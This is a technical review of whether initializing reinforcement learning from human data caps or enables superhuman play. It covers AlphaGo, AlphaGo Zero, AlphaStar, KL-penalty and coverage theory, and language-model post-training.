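# Does starting from human data limit or enable superhuman strategies in reinforcement learning?

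## What it means to start from human data

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program is rewarded for good results, and training makes the actions that led to the reward more likely. The program's designers must first choose how it behaves at the start. It can learn to copy human play from recorded games, or it can begin by acting at random, with little more than the rules.

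DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has trained game-playing programs both with and without human data, and the results seem to conflict. In 2017 its program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without any human games and beat the earlier versions of AlphaGo, which had learned from such games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* warned that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems that copy it. Two years later AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II, reached the top league of human players after starting from human replays. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* called the use of human data "critical", and a version trained without it rated below the game's built-in "very easy" opponent.

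Human data seems to have held one program back and made the other possible, but the two games are very different, and the programs used human data in different ways.

### The basic terms, in one Go position

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid and try to surround territory. In an invented example, it is Black's turn early in the game, and only three moves are worth considering. One is a solid corner move that most strong players would choose. Another extends along the side. The third looks odd and almost no human plays it, but it is the best move.

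A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the Go programs, it is a neural network that takes the board as input and outputs a probability for every legal move. Suppose the policy gives the corner move 70%, the side move 29.9% and the odd move 0.1%. The value of a position is the chance of winning from it. Suppose this is 50% after the corner move, 49% after the side move and 55% after the odd one. The reward is the score used in training. In Go it is sparse, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero for every move before the end. A game lasts around 150 moves, so the reward does not show which moves won or lost the game.

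Supervised learning, or imitation, ignores the reward. For the original AlphaGo, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server. They adjusted its weights θ by the rule Δθ ∝ ∂ log p(a|s)/∂θ, where a is the move the human made in position s. Each step makes the human's move a little more probable. The trained network picked the expert's move in 57% of positions not used in training. The rule doesn't take winning into account, so if one strong player in a thousand chooses an unusual move, a perfect imitator will give it a probability of 0.1%, however good the move is.

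The rule for reinforcement learning in the same program looks almost identical: Δθ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a|s)/∂θ. Here a is a move the network itself made, and z is the result of the game, +1 or −1. A win raises the probability of every move the network made in that game, and a loss lowers it. Over many games, moves that win more often become more probable, so the odd move's probability should rise. But the network rarely plays it. It takes roughly 400 tries to tell a move that wins 55% of the time from one that wins 50% with any confidence, and at one try per thousand visits, that means 400,000 visits to this position. (A real network needs fewer, because what it learns in one position carries over to similar ones.) A starting policy's coverage is the probability it gives to the actions that good strategies need, and it matters in nearly everything that follows.

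The games come from self-play, in which the agent plays against itself or its earlier versions. The 2016 team drew each opponent at random from a pool of past versions to keep the network from overfitting to its latest version. Self-play provides an endless supply of opponents of about the right strength, but a bad habit that both sides share may go uncorrected because neither exploits it.

Researchers mostly measure progress with Elo, a scale on which the rating difference between two players predicts how often each wins. A gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. If learning the odd move and others like it raised a program's win rate against its former self from 50% to 55%, its rating would rise by about 35 points. Ratings only have meaning within the pool of players that produced them, so a Go program's rating can't be compared with a StarCraft program's.

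### Four routes for human data

The simplest way to start from human data is human initialization, which uses the weights of a network trained to imitate human play as the starting weights for reinforcement learning. The 2016 team gave the reinforcement-learning network the same structure as the imitation network, copied the weights across, and then changed them through self-play. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. After the weights are copied, no term in the training objective refers to human play, so any lasting human influence has to come from the starting weights. They affect which moves the network tries often enough to learn about and which board patterns its layers already detect.

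AlphaStar also began from imitation weights, but its training added a penalty throughout reinforcement learning whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation policy. The penalty was based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), which sums over actions and equals zero when the two policies agree. Suppose that in the Go position the network has moved to playing the odd move 80% of the time and the others 10% each. With p as the human policy and q as the new one, and natural logarithms, the divergence is about 1.68. The change lifts Black's winning chance from 49.7% to 53.9%, which is worth 0.084 in reward. If this were the only decision in the game, the change would increase reward minus penalty only if the weight on the penalty were below about 0.05. With a heavier penalty, training would pull the network back towards the human move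 even after it had found the better one. If the penalty's weight stays fixed, this pull continues throughout training, while the influence of the starting weights can fade.

Human data can also set a target. From each replay, Vinyals and colleagues extracted a summary of the player's strategy: the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed, plus the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared during the game. In training, they drew a summary at random and gave the agent extra reward for following it, based on how many edits separated its build order from the human one. Each kind of extra reward was active only a quarter of the time, and the agent had no target in some training games or in its games against humans. The equivalent in Go would be a bonus for opening with a sequence from a recorded game, regardless of whether the agent went on to win. This kind of target constrains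 the agent's plan but leaves it fairly free in how to carry it out. Because the summaries came from many different players, the agent also had to maintain a wide range of strategies.

The remaining way human data can affect play is through search. Go programs look ahead with Monte Carlo tree search rather than simply playing the policy's most probable move. The search simulates many continuations and runs more simulations of moves that look promising. At each step it picks the move with the highest Q + u, where Q is the average result for that move so far and u is proportional to P/(1 + N). N is the number of times simulations have tried the move, and P is its prior, the probability that a policy network gave it beforehand. In the 2016 AlphaGo, P came directly from the network trained to imitate human moves.

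If the search initially rates all three moves equally, so that only u separates them, the odd move gets its first simulation after roughly 1,000 others, about 700 for the corner move and 300 for the side move. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in its training games, which would be enough to find that the odd move was good. If the odd move came up a few moves deeper in the tree, where a position might receive only a dozen simulations, the search would never try it.

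In the 2016 work, the imitation network was a better prior for the search than the reinforcement-learning network, even though the reinforcement-learning network had easily beaten it head to head. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because humans spread their choices over several promising moves, while reinforcement learning settles on the single best one. The human prior therefore probably made the search wider than the reinforcement-learning network, the alternative available at the time, would have.

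AlphaGo Zero used none of these routes. It started from random weights with no human examples, which is what people mean when they call it tabula rasa, but it still relied on human knowledge. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues list what they supplied: the rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected. They also took the network's design from image recognition and tuned the search settings on a preliminary run.

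### Three claims

Much of the disagreement about human data comes from running together three different statements.

The most modest of these claims is that pure imitation cannot far exceed its teachers. The AlphaGo Zero paper's remark about a ceiling concerns this case, since it refers to systems trained to replicate expert decisions. Such a network is trained to predict the human move, so once it does that perfectly it has nothing further to learn. It may still play somewhat better than its teachers, because a network that always plays its most probable move can filter out the blunders that any single player makes. One can test the claim by rating the imitator and its teachers on the same scale, as with AlphaStar. Before any reinforcement learning, AlphaStar's agents learned from players rated above 3,500 on the game's own ladder, then trained further on winning games by players rated above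 6,200. The resulting agents had an average rating of 3,699. This fits the claim but is only weak evidence for it, since an agent that copies badly will fall short of its teachers whether or not a perfect copy could surpass them.

A stronger claim is that reinforcement learning stays limited when it starts from imitation. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in their announcement of AlphaGo Zero, described the program as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The earlier versions had all been trained with reinforcement learning too, so the phrase implies that their human start still constrained them. "Limited" has to mean that the agent ends up weaker than it would have been with the same training from a random start, or that it never finds certain strategies. It cannot mean "no better than humans", because AlphaGo Master, which had a human start, beat top professionals 60–0 in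 online games.

Showing that human data limits an agent's eventual strength takes two runs with the same network, search and computing budget, differing only in the human data and long enough to reveal whether the gap closes. AlphaGo Master differs from AlphaGo Zero in its handcrafted input features as well as its human start, so a match between them can't by itself isolate the effect of the human data. Game records help if they contain strong moves that only the agent trained from scratch found. Laboratory studies of plasticity, a network's ability to go on learning from new data after earlier training, also help. A result about one way of using human data may reveal little about the others. For example, a ceiling caused by a KL penalty for departing from a human-trained policy is not evidence that starting from human-trained weights imposes one.

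The last claim, by contrast, is that without a human start, reinforcement learning finds nothing in the available compute. In *AlphaStar* (2019), its announcement of the StarCraft result, DeepMind wrote that a system without prior knowledge would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies. An AlphaStar agent has about 10^26 possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. Any first attempt at building air units will make it play worse, and random exploration is very unlikely to find the long sequence of actions that builds them and then uses them well. Learning from scratch is easier in Go, because even two random players finish a game and the rules always produce a winner, so the reward carries some information from the start.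 Two random StarCraft players would seldom destroy each other's bases.

On this view, human data is a scaffold that helps an agent reach strategies it would not otherwise reach in the available training. The direct evidence comes from ablations, experiments in which researchers remove one component of a system and measure what is lost. But an agent that fails in an ablation might succeed with ten times as much training. The claim also weakens if agents learn games of similar difficulty without human play, though that depends on what replaced it, such as rewards that the designers wrote by hand to mark progress.

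All three claims could be true together. Human data could be necessary in StarCraft and a hindrance in Go. It could even be both for the same agent, if a penalty that preserves useful human strategies early in training later stops the agent from abandoning them.

The same question applies to language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Their developers first train a network to predict text, most of it written by people, and then apply reinforcement learning with rewards for things like solving a mathematics problem correctly or writing a program that passes its tests. This is human initialization on an enormous scale, and many training recipes also add a KL penalty towards the starting model. A tabula rasa control is hard to arrange because a network with random weights outputs nonsense, so there would be practically no correct answers to reward. It is therefore hard to doubt that human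 data helps as a scaffold. The open question about the ceiling is whether reinforcement learning can lead a model to ways of solving problems that its human text did not contain, or mainly makes it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

The review of the evidence begins with theory because it gives conditions under which low coverage does or does not stop an agent from finding the best strategy. It then covers the Go programs, the experiments in which agents failed without human play, and the agents that learned hard games without it. It next covers two kinds of measurement of play: how well programs predict human moves compared with how strongly they play, and which new strategies they found or missed. It then turns to the mechanism, with training experiments on what pretrained networks keep and lose. The work on language models follows because it has no tabula rasa control,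 so interpreting it depends on the earlier evidence. The review ends with the arguments researchers have built on all these results.

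## Theory: how the starting policy affects what reinforcement learning can find

Some tasks reward the agent only if it chooses the right action at every step. If such a task has 20 steps and 10 possible actions at each step, a policy that picks at random succeeds on average once in 10^20 attempts. A computer making a billion attempts a second would take about 3,000 years to succeed once. Until then every attempt earns zero, so reinforcement learning has no basis for making some actions more likely than others.

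A policy trained on human play might choose the right action with probability 0.9 at every step. Over 20 steps, it then succeeds with probability 0.9^20, about 12%, so roughly one attempt in eight earns a reward and training can begin at once.

But the best strategy may include a step that humans almost never take. If the human prior gives that step a probability of 0.001 and each of the other 19 steps 0.9, the chance of success falls to 0.9^19 × 0.001, or about one in 7,400. A policy that copied humans on the 19 steps and chose at random on the unusual one would succeed about once in 74 attempts. The human prior therefore makes this strategy about 10^16 times easier to find than random play does, but 100 times harder than the policy that chooses at random only on the unusual step.

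Each further unusual step multiplies the number of attempts needed. With two, the policy succeeds once in 6.7 million attempts, and with three, once in 6 billion. A program that can play a few million games would probably find the strategy with one unusual step and miss the one with three. If seven or more of the 20 steps are unusual, the human policy succeeds less often than random play, although neither would succeed in practice.

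This assumes that the reward comes only at the end. If the agent got a signal after each correct step, even a random policy could learn the steps one at a time, in about 10 tries each, or about 200 in total.

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives an example in which an agent walks along a row of n positions towards a goal at the right-hand end, and two of its three actions move it left. A random policy takes 3(2^n − n − 1) steps on average to reach the goal, which is about 10^15 for 50 positions. Any method that learns only from its own play has to run at least that long before it can improve. If imitating someone who knew the way raised the probability of moving right from one third to 0.9, the agent would reach the goal in about 60 steps.

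Random wandering is a poor way to explore, but there are better ones. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that algorithms can get close to the best possible reward with resources that grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. But that size includes the number of states, and Go has far more positions than any program could visit.

### What a KL penalty allows

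In the earlier Go example, a heavy KL penalty pulled the agent back from a better move that it had already found. A short derivation gives the strength of that pull for any strategy. Write π₀ for the starting policy, r(a) for the reward of strategy a, and β for the weight on the penalty. Training then maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one strategy to another can't raise the total. Adding a little probability to strategy a changes J at the rate r(a) − β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β, so this quantity must be equal for all strategies. Solving for π(a) gives

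π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The penalty therefore lets a strategy's odds against a rival grow by a factor of exp(Δ/β) and no more, where Δ is its advantage in reward.

Take a strategy with a prior probability of one in a million and a reward advantage of 1 over everything else the agent does.

| Penalty weight β | Factor exp(1/β) | Probability at the optimum |
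|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.072 | 1 million | 50% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

Halving the penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 takes the strategy from rarely used to nearly all of the agent's play. The switch happens around β = Δ/ln(1/π₀), where Δ is the strategy's reward advantage and π₀ is its prior probability. Because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the prior, making the strategy a thousand times rarer lowers it by only about a third. The reward advantage has a much larger effect. A new move in Go that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55% is worth 0.1 in reward, and with the same prior of one in a million it would need β below about 0.007. A fixed penalty is therefore most restrictive for strategies that are rare and only slightly better, as most improvements on expert play probably are.

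If the prior is exactly zero, the strategy stays at zero, because zero times any exponential is zero.

These results depend on the order of the policies in the KL divergence. The formula above uses KL(new‖old), which penalizes the agent for adopting actions that the old policy rarely chose. The earlier Go example used KL(old‖new), which penalizes it for abandoning actions that the old policy often chose. With KL(old‖new) and β = 0.1, the one-in-a-million strategy would end up with about 90% of the probability instead of 2%, so a KL penalty towards human play can limit the agent tightly or loosely.

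### Why a probability above zero may not help

Neural-network policies almost always end in a softmax, which turns a score θ(a) for each action into the probability exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(b)). Because an exponential is always positive, every action has a nonzero probability, so strictly speaking, starting from human data does not rule out any action.

In practice, the agent learns from the games it plays. If a strategy has a probability of 10^-9 and training lasts a million games, there is a 0.1% chance that it will appear at least once. With rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the estimated gradient is zero unless the batch contains a success. Training also reinforces other strategies, which makes the rare one even less likely because all the probabilities must add up to 1.

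Perfect information would not fully solve this. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, study the case where the learner knows the exact gradient and has no need to sample. For a single decision, each update changes an action's score by an amount proportional to

π(a) · (r(a) − average reward).

Because of the factor π(a), an action with a probability of one in a million gets about a millionth as large an update as a common action with the same advantage.

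When the policy is a neural network, the same weights determine the probabilities of different actions, so success with one strategy can raise the probability of a similar one that the agent has never tried. The size of this effect depends on how similarly the network represents the two strategies.

### How a competent style can block a better one

Some strategies pay off only if several habits change together. Suppose a player's human style wins 50% of games. Changing its opening alone, or its timing alone, cuts that to 40%, while changing both raises it to 60%. If the policy picks the new opening with probability x and the new timing with probability y, independently, its win rate is

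0.5 − 0.1x − 0.1y + 0.3xy.

A little more of the new opening helps only if y is above one third. An agent that starts from human play, with x and y both at 1%, finds that each departure loses, and training pushes both back towards zero. One that starts by choosing at random, with x and y at 50%, gains from both changes and ends up with the 60% style. Here the human start leads to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, and the random start avoids it. (The random start has only two decisions to get right. If 18 ordinary steps also had to go right before any game could be won, the random agent would never see a win.)

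The trap is weaker if the agent can see which opening it played. It can then learn the new timing from the few games where it chose the new opening, and once it has, training rewards that opening too. But these games become rarer as training discourages the opening, so the agent escapes the trap only if it learns the timing before they become too rare.

Mei and colleagues show how much training speed can depend on the starting policy. Their example has three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Two starting policies each put 94% on the worst action. One gives the best action 5% and the second-best 1%, and the other swaps these two figures. Training gets close to the optimum in about 100 updates from the first policy, but takes more than 7,000 from the second. Under the second policy, the 0.9 action's score at first grows more than four times as fast as the best action's, because the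 policy chooses it five times as often. The policy soon chooses the 0.9 action most of the time. Once the average reward is near 0.9, the best action's score grows slowly, because its advantage is only 0.1 and its probability is still small. If the 0.9 action is a strong human style and the 1.0 action a superhuman one, the agent spends a long time just below the best play.

The same paper proves that the plateau does end, since with exact gradients and a single decision, the policy always reaches the optimum eventually. It also proves a guarantee for starting at random. If all K actions begin with equal probability, the probability of the best one never falls below 1/K, and the shortfall after t updates is at most 5K²/t. This bound is useful for three actions, but if each complete 20-step sequence counts as an action, K is 10^20 and the bound is uninformative until about 10^40 updates.

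With several decisions in a row, the delays can get much worse. Kakade and Langford describe an agent that moves between two states and begins by spending 20% of its time in the one with the better reward. It first learns to collect more reward in the other state, which makes it stay there. Its share of time in the better state falls to about 10^-7, and its average reward stays flat for millions of updates. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a longer chain of decisions in which the best action's score keeps falling early in training, even with exact gradients.

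These examples show that a policy can hit a ceiling because further improvement would take too long, as well as because it is impossible. A policy that needs 10^15 more updates to improve is limited in practice, but a one-week experiment can't distinguish it from one that would have improved in the second week.

### The prior in tree search

AlphaGo Zero's search explores in a different way from a policy that samples its own moves, because it always takes the move with the highest Q + U. Silver and colleagues give the exploration term U in full:

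U = c · P · √(total visits to the position) / (1 + N).

P and N are the move's prior and visit count, as before, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The square root grows as the search goes on, reaching 40 after 1,600 simulations, and this raises the scores of moves the search has neglected.

With c = 1, an untried move with a prior of 0.0001 then has U = 0.0001 × 40 = 0.004. A favoured move with a prior of 0.7 and 1,100 visits has U = 0.7 × 40 / 1,101 = 0.025, about six times as large. If the two moves have equal estimated values, the untried one gets its first visit after about 10,000 simulations, but AlphaGo Zero's search stops at 1,600.

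The prior suppresses unusual moves most strongly when the player is doing well with the usual ones. In the published description, Q starts at 0 for an untried move, which means an even game on a scale from −1 to +1. If Black is slightly ahead and the familiar moves average 0.1, the rare move needs U above 0.1, which takes more than a million simulations. If Black is behind and the familiar moves average −0.1, an untried move looks better than any of them, and the search soon tries it.

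During self-play training, Silver and colleagues added random noise to the priors at the root, the position where the program is about to move. Each root prior became 0.75 times the network's prior plus 0.25 times a random share, drawn from a distribution that puts most of its weight on a few moves. A typical Go position has several hundred legal moves, and in any one search the noise boosts about 30 of them enough for the search to visit them. For a given move with a prior of 0.0001, this happens in roughly one search in eleven, and in about one in fifty the noise lifts the prior above 1%.

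A boost like that can be enough for the search to favor the move. Suppose the noise raises the rare move's prior to 1%, and the network correctly estimates that the resulting position is 0.1 better than the alternatives. The search would then give the move about 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations. AlphaGo Zero trains its network to match the visit counts, so one lucky search would train the network to assign the move a higher prior. A policy that learned only from wins and losses would need hundreds of games with the move to detect the same advantage.

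This depends on the network judging the new position correctly. If the move is good only because of an odd follow-up two moves later, the search has to find that follow-up deeper in the tree, where no noise is added. Self-play helps a little because the program sometimes plays the first move anyway, and the next position then becomes a root with its own noise.

The search's dependence on the prior is a kind of KL penalty. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that the visit counts approximate the policy that maximizes average Q minus λ · KL(prior‖policy), which is a looser penalty than KL(policy‖prior). Visiting a move lowers its U, so the search tends to even out the scores Q + U across moves. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that these scores are equal at the optimum of the penalized problem. *Variance-Aware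 Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) writes the weight as λ = c√N/(|A| + N), where N is now the total number of simulations and |A| is the number of available moves. On an empty Go board, λ is about 0.02c after 1,600 simulations and 0.0025c after 160,000, so a longer search follows the prior less.

Designers can also use this to keep a program close to human play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) takes a prior learned from human games and varies c. When c is very large, the search reproduces the human policy, and when c is near zero, it picks the move with the highest Q.

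The equivalence can fail for unusual moves, because the penalized problem assumes a Q value for every move, while the search has a real estimate only for moves it has visited. In the formula, a low prior only mildly penalizes a move, but in an actual search it can keep the program from ever learning the move's value.

### Formal results on coverage

Kakade and Langford turned the idea of a good start into a guarantee. Their method assumes that the agent can begin its practice from situations drawn from a chosen distribution μ, and that it has a learning procedure which, averaged over the situations it visits, finds improvements to within an error ε. The method stops after a limited number of improvements, and the final policy falls short of the best one by at most

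2ε/(1−γ)² · max over s of d*(s)/μ(s).

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, and d*(s) is how often the best policy visits situation s. The ratio is large when the best policy often visits situations that practice rarely covers. If expert games supply the practice positions, and the best policy visits some type of position 1% of the time while the experts reached it once in a million, the ratio is 10,000, which makes the guarantee 10,000 times weaker. The agent may still succeed, but the theorem can't rule out failure. Kakade and Langford suggested choosing μ from prior knowledge of where a good policy goes, which is a formal argument for using human data to choose practice positions. Langford's overview, *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, describes the result as assuming an oracle for the optimal state distribution, and human games are at best a rough substitute for that.

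In more recent work on language models, one choice is a complete response to a prompt, and the starting policy is a "base model" trained to predict text. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) measure coverage by a coefficient C, the largest ratio between the probability that the best KL-penalized policy gives a response and the probability that the base model gives it. They distinguish the number of rewards the learner must collect from the amount of computing it must do.

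An earlier result that they build on shows that a method that samples from its current policy, with no bonus for novelty, can need to observe at least on the order of min{C, exp(R/β)} rewards, where R is the largest reward. In the one-in-a-million example above, that is about a million rewards at β = 0.05 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The heavier penalty lowers the number only because the policy it favors seldom uses the better strategy.

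A method that deliberately seeks out informative responses needs a number of rewards that doesn't depend on C, because what it learns from one response carries over to others with shared features. But the computation can't shrink in the same way. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that accesses the model only by sampling from it must, in the worst case, draw at least on the order of min{C, exp(R/β)} samples. Their algorithm uses few rewards, and its computation is polynomial in C. These results assume that policies are linear in a fixed set of features and that the best policy can be written in this form.

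In practice a model gets its coverage from imitation, and *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, gives a way to measure that coverage. The coverage profile at N is the probability that a response drawn from a target policy is at least N times as likely under the target as under the model, so a lower value means better coverage. If the target always plays the odd Go move and the model plays it with probability 0.001, the profile is 1 at N = 100 and 0 at N = 2,000. Chen and colleagues prove that the profile determines, up to constant factors, how far the model falls short of the target when it makes about N attempts and keeps the best. They also prove that training a model to predict the next word tends to produce good coverage of the training data, and that coverage improves faster with more data than the usual prediction score does.

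The theorems assume that the model class can represent the data distribution and that the data already contain good responses with reasonable probability. On reinforcement learning itself, the paper says only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary".

The assumption about the data largely fails to account for superhuman strategies, as a simple case from the paper shows. Suppose humans choose a move once in a thousand times, and the data include 500 visits to the position. There is a 61% chance that the move never appears, and a model that imitates the data perfectly then gives it zero probability. The KL divergence from human play is then infinite, but the coverage profile records a failure of only 0.001, because the model can produce all but one in a thousand human choices. This loss is small if the goal is to match human play. But if the move is rare because humans undervalue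 it, the model has lost the kind of move that reinforcement learning would need to find to surpass them.

Two theory papers from 2026 address the question directly for reinforcement learning. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, assume one correct response per prompt, fixed features, and a clear margin between the correct next word and every wrong one. If the base model gives the correct response with probability α, the learner needs a number of rewards roughly proportional to 1/α. When the base model is hardly better than guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. In the worst case, no method of training the base model avoids this unless it uses enough labelled examples to make the model almost perfect already. In their simulation, problems that the base model had almost no chance of solving stayed unsolved when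 the reward came only at the end. The model learned to solve them when it received a reward after each word, because the number of rewards needed then grows in proportion to the length. This formalizes the 20-step example, where rewarding each step reduces 10^20 attempts to 200.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show that good coverage at the start doesn't guarantee fast learning. They construct a problem where the base model gives a best response with probability at least one in six, so sampling a handful of responses and keeping the best would solve it. Starting from this model, the basic policy-gradient method first moves probability onto responses that are good but not the best, even with exact gradients. Reward rises steadily while the probability of the best response collapses, and the number of updates needed grows exponentially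 as the target gets closer to perfect. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-perfect final policy pulls back only after the collapse.

Their remedy is to keep the penalty strong and to reset its reference to the agent's latest policy after each round of training. If each round reaches its optimum, then after t rounds

π_t(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(t · r(a)/β).

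At β = 0.1, the one-in-a-million strategy reaches a probability of 2.2% after the first round and 99.8% after the second. The penalty therefore limits the policy largely because the reference is held fixed. Huang and colleagues prove that the approach still works when each round is only approximately optimal, provided the error is small, and that for most prompts the best responses stay at least half as likely as they were in the base model. The full guarantees for practical algorithms again assume that the reward is linear in fixed features. A strategy that starts with zero probability stays at zero through every reset, and the number of samples needed is still higher when good responses are rarer in the base model.

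### What theory leaves to experiment

The probability that a policy trained on human games gives to strategies better than any human's has to be measured on real programs, because no theorem supplies it. At 0.001, reinforcement learning would probably sample such strategies often enough to learn from them, but at 10^-9 it would have almost no chance of finding them without some form of search or exploration. The typical value may differ between Go, where an unusual move is still one of a few hundred legal ones, and StarCraft, where a new plan takes hundreds of coordinated actions.

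Most of the theory also assumes fixed features, but a real network's features change throughout training. Training on human data might build features that make new strategies easier to recognize, or it might leave the network less able to learn. The papers on language models also treat each response as a single choice with a fixed reward. In self-play the opponent improves too, so a habit that wins early in training may lose later, and a better opponent could push an agent out of a local optimum where it would stay in a fixed environment.

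The proofs of failure are worst-case results. They show that the method is slow on some problem, but the problems people care about may be easier. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that the effect also occurs outside these constructed problems. Models that began with almost no probability of producing the target behaviour failed to learn it at all from a reward given only for success. This supports the need for coverage of the target, but it doesn't show that the coverage has to come from human data. AlphaGo Zero's network, for example, began with nearly even probabilities over the legal moves and learned to play well through search and self-play.

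## Go experiments: AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero compared

AlphaGo Zero had a forerunner in backgammon. Around 1990 Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built Neurogammon by training a neural network on moves chosen by an expert. His next program, TD-Gammon, started from random weights and learned by playing itself. It used temporal-difference learning. At each turn it estimated its chance of winning, then shifted that estimate towards the one it made a turn later, or towards the actual result at the end of the game. With only the raw board as input, TD-Gammon was about as strong as Neurogammon. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's handcrafted features, which describe a position in terms that matter to experts, it became much stronger and came close to the best human players.

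So self-play beat imitation when both networks had the same features. But Neurogammon learned only by imitation, so the comparison doesn't show how TD-Gammon would have done if it had started from Neurogammon's weights. Backgammon also suits self-play unusually well because the dice lead even poor players into many kinds of position, whereas in Go the variety has to come from the program's own play. And TD-Gammon still relied on human knowledge through its features, as Silver and colleagues point out in the AlphaGo Zero paper.

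### How the 2016 AlphaGo used human games

AlphaGo first trained by imitation on positions from 160,000 games on the KGS server between players ranked 6 to 9 dan, the top of the server's scale. This took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). It then trained for one day on the same number of GPUs through self-play with the win-or-lose update, playing 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games. The resulting network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of games, a gain of about 240 Elo points.

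Silver and colleagues also tested the improved network, without any search, against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The network won 85% of the games, while the best earlier network, trained only by imitation, had won 11%. Starting from human data didn't stop reinforcement learning from improving on human play, but one day of training is too short to show where the improvement would have ended.

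The third stage trained a value network, which takes a position and predicts who will win. The team first trained it on the human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorized the results of particular games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. To fix this, the team generated 30 million self-play games and took a single position from each. The error was then 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

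Human play still influenced AlphaGo's value network through the way its self-play training games were generated. In each game, the imitation network played both sides up to a randomly chosen move number, the program then made one completely random legal move, and the reinforcement-learning network played out the rest. The value network therefore learned from self-play results who was winning, but in positions that human-like play tends to reach, plus one random move. In the terms of Kakade and Langford's theorem, human play largely determined the practice positions.

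The last component, the search, took its move priors from the imitation network. It evaluated each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a quick game played to the end by a small, fast policy trained on 8 million human positions from another server. The full single-machine program was rated 2,890. When the team removed or replaced one component at a time, the rating fell to 2,416 without the value network, 2,177 without rollouts, and 2,077 with priors from a simple pattern-matching policy instead of the policy network.

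Self-play improved AlphaGo's judgement of positions but made its move suggestions less useful to the search. The imitation network gave the search better priors than the stronger reinforcement-learning network did, but the value network worked better when trained on games finished by the reinforcement-learning network than on games finished by the imitation network.

Silver and colleagues' explanation is that humans spread their choices over several good moves, while reinforcement learning settles on one. This fits how the search uses the policy network's probabilities to choose which moves to try. Suppose the favoured move is a mistake and the second choice is correct. If the human-trained network gives the second choice 10%, the search tries it after about ten simulations. If self-play has pushed it down to 0.1%, that takes about a thousand. A narrow policy loses little when it plays without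 search, since its first choice only needs to be good most of the time, but a search needs the policy to give the correct move enough probability to be tried.

The paper does not test this explanation, and it reports no win rate for the comparison inside the search. One test would be to flatten the stronger network's probabilities until they were as spread out as the human-trained network's, then rerun the match. If the flattened network won, the advantage of human data would come from its spread, which a designer can supply in other ways. If it still lost, the human-trained network would have to be better at choosing which alternative moves to search.

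AlphaGo Fan, the version in the 2016 paper, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol, the winner of eighteen international titles, 4–1 five months later, had larger networks. Its value network also learned from games that the full program had played using search, and the team repeated this step several times. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues describe this training procedure as a first step towards learning tabula rasa.

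### AlphaGo Zero's design and results

AlphaGo Zero replaced the separate policy and value networks with one network that outputs both move probabilities p and a predicted result v. It dropped rollouts and handcrafted features, and its input was only the positions of the stones over the last eight turns and whose turn it was. Training minimized

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term pushes the predicted result v towards the actual result z. The second trains the network to match the search, because π(a) is based on the share of the search's visits that went to move a. The last term keeps the weights θ small.

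In the 2016 AlphaGo, self-play made every move the network had played in a won game more probable, and over time the network concentrated its probability on a few moves. AlphaGo Zero instead trains its network to match how the search divides its simulations. If the search splits 1,600 simulations 900, 600 and 100 between three moves, the network learns to give them probabilities of 56%, 38% and 6%. A network trained this way can keep some of the breadth that had made the human prior useful, so the 2016 finding that human priors work better in search than self-play priors doesn't carry over to it.

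For the first 30 moves of each self-play game, AlphaGo Zero's training targets were the full shares of search visits that each move received. After that, the program always played the most-visited move, and Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) point out in *ELF OpenGo* that DeepMind left it ambiguous whether the training targets narrowed as well. Their open-source version of the method, built at Facebook's AI laboratory, kept the full visit shares throughout.

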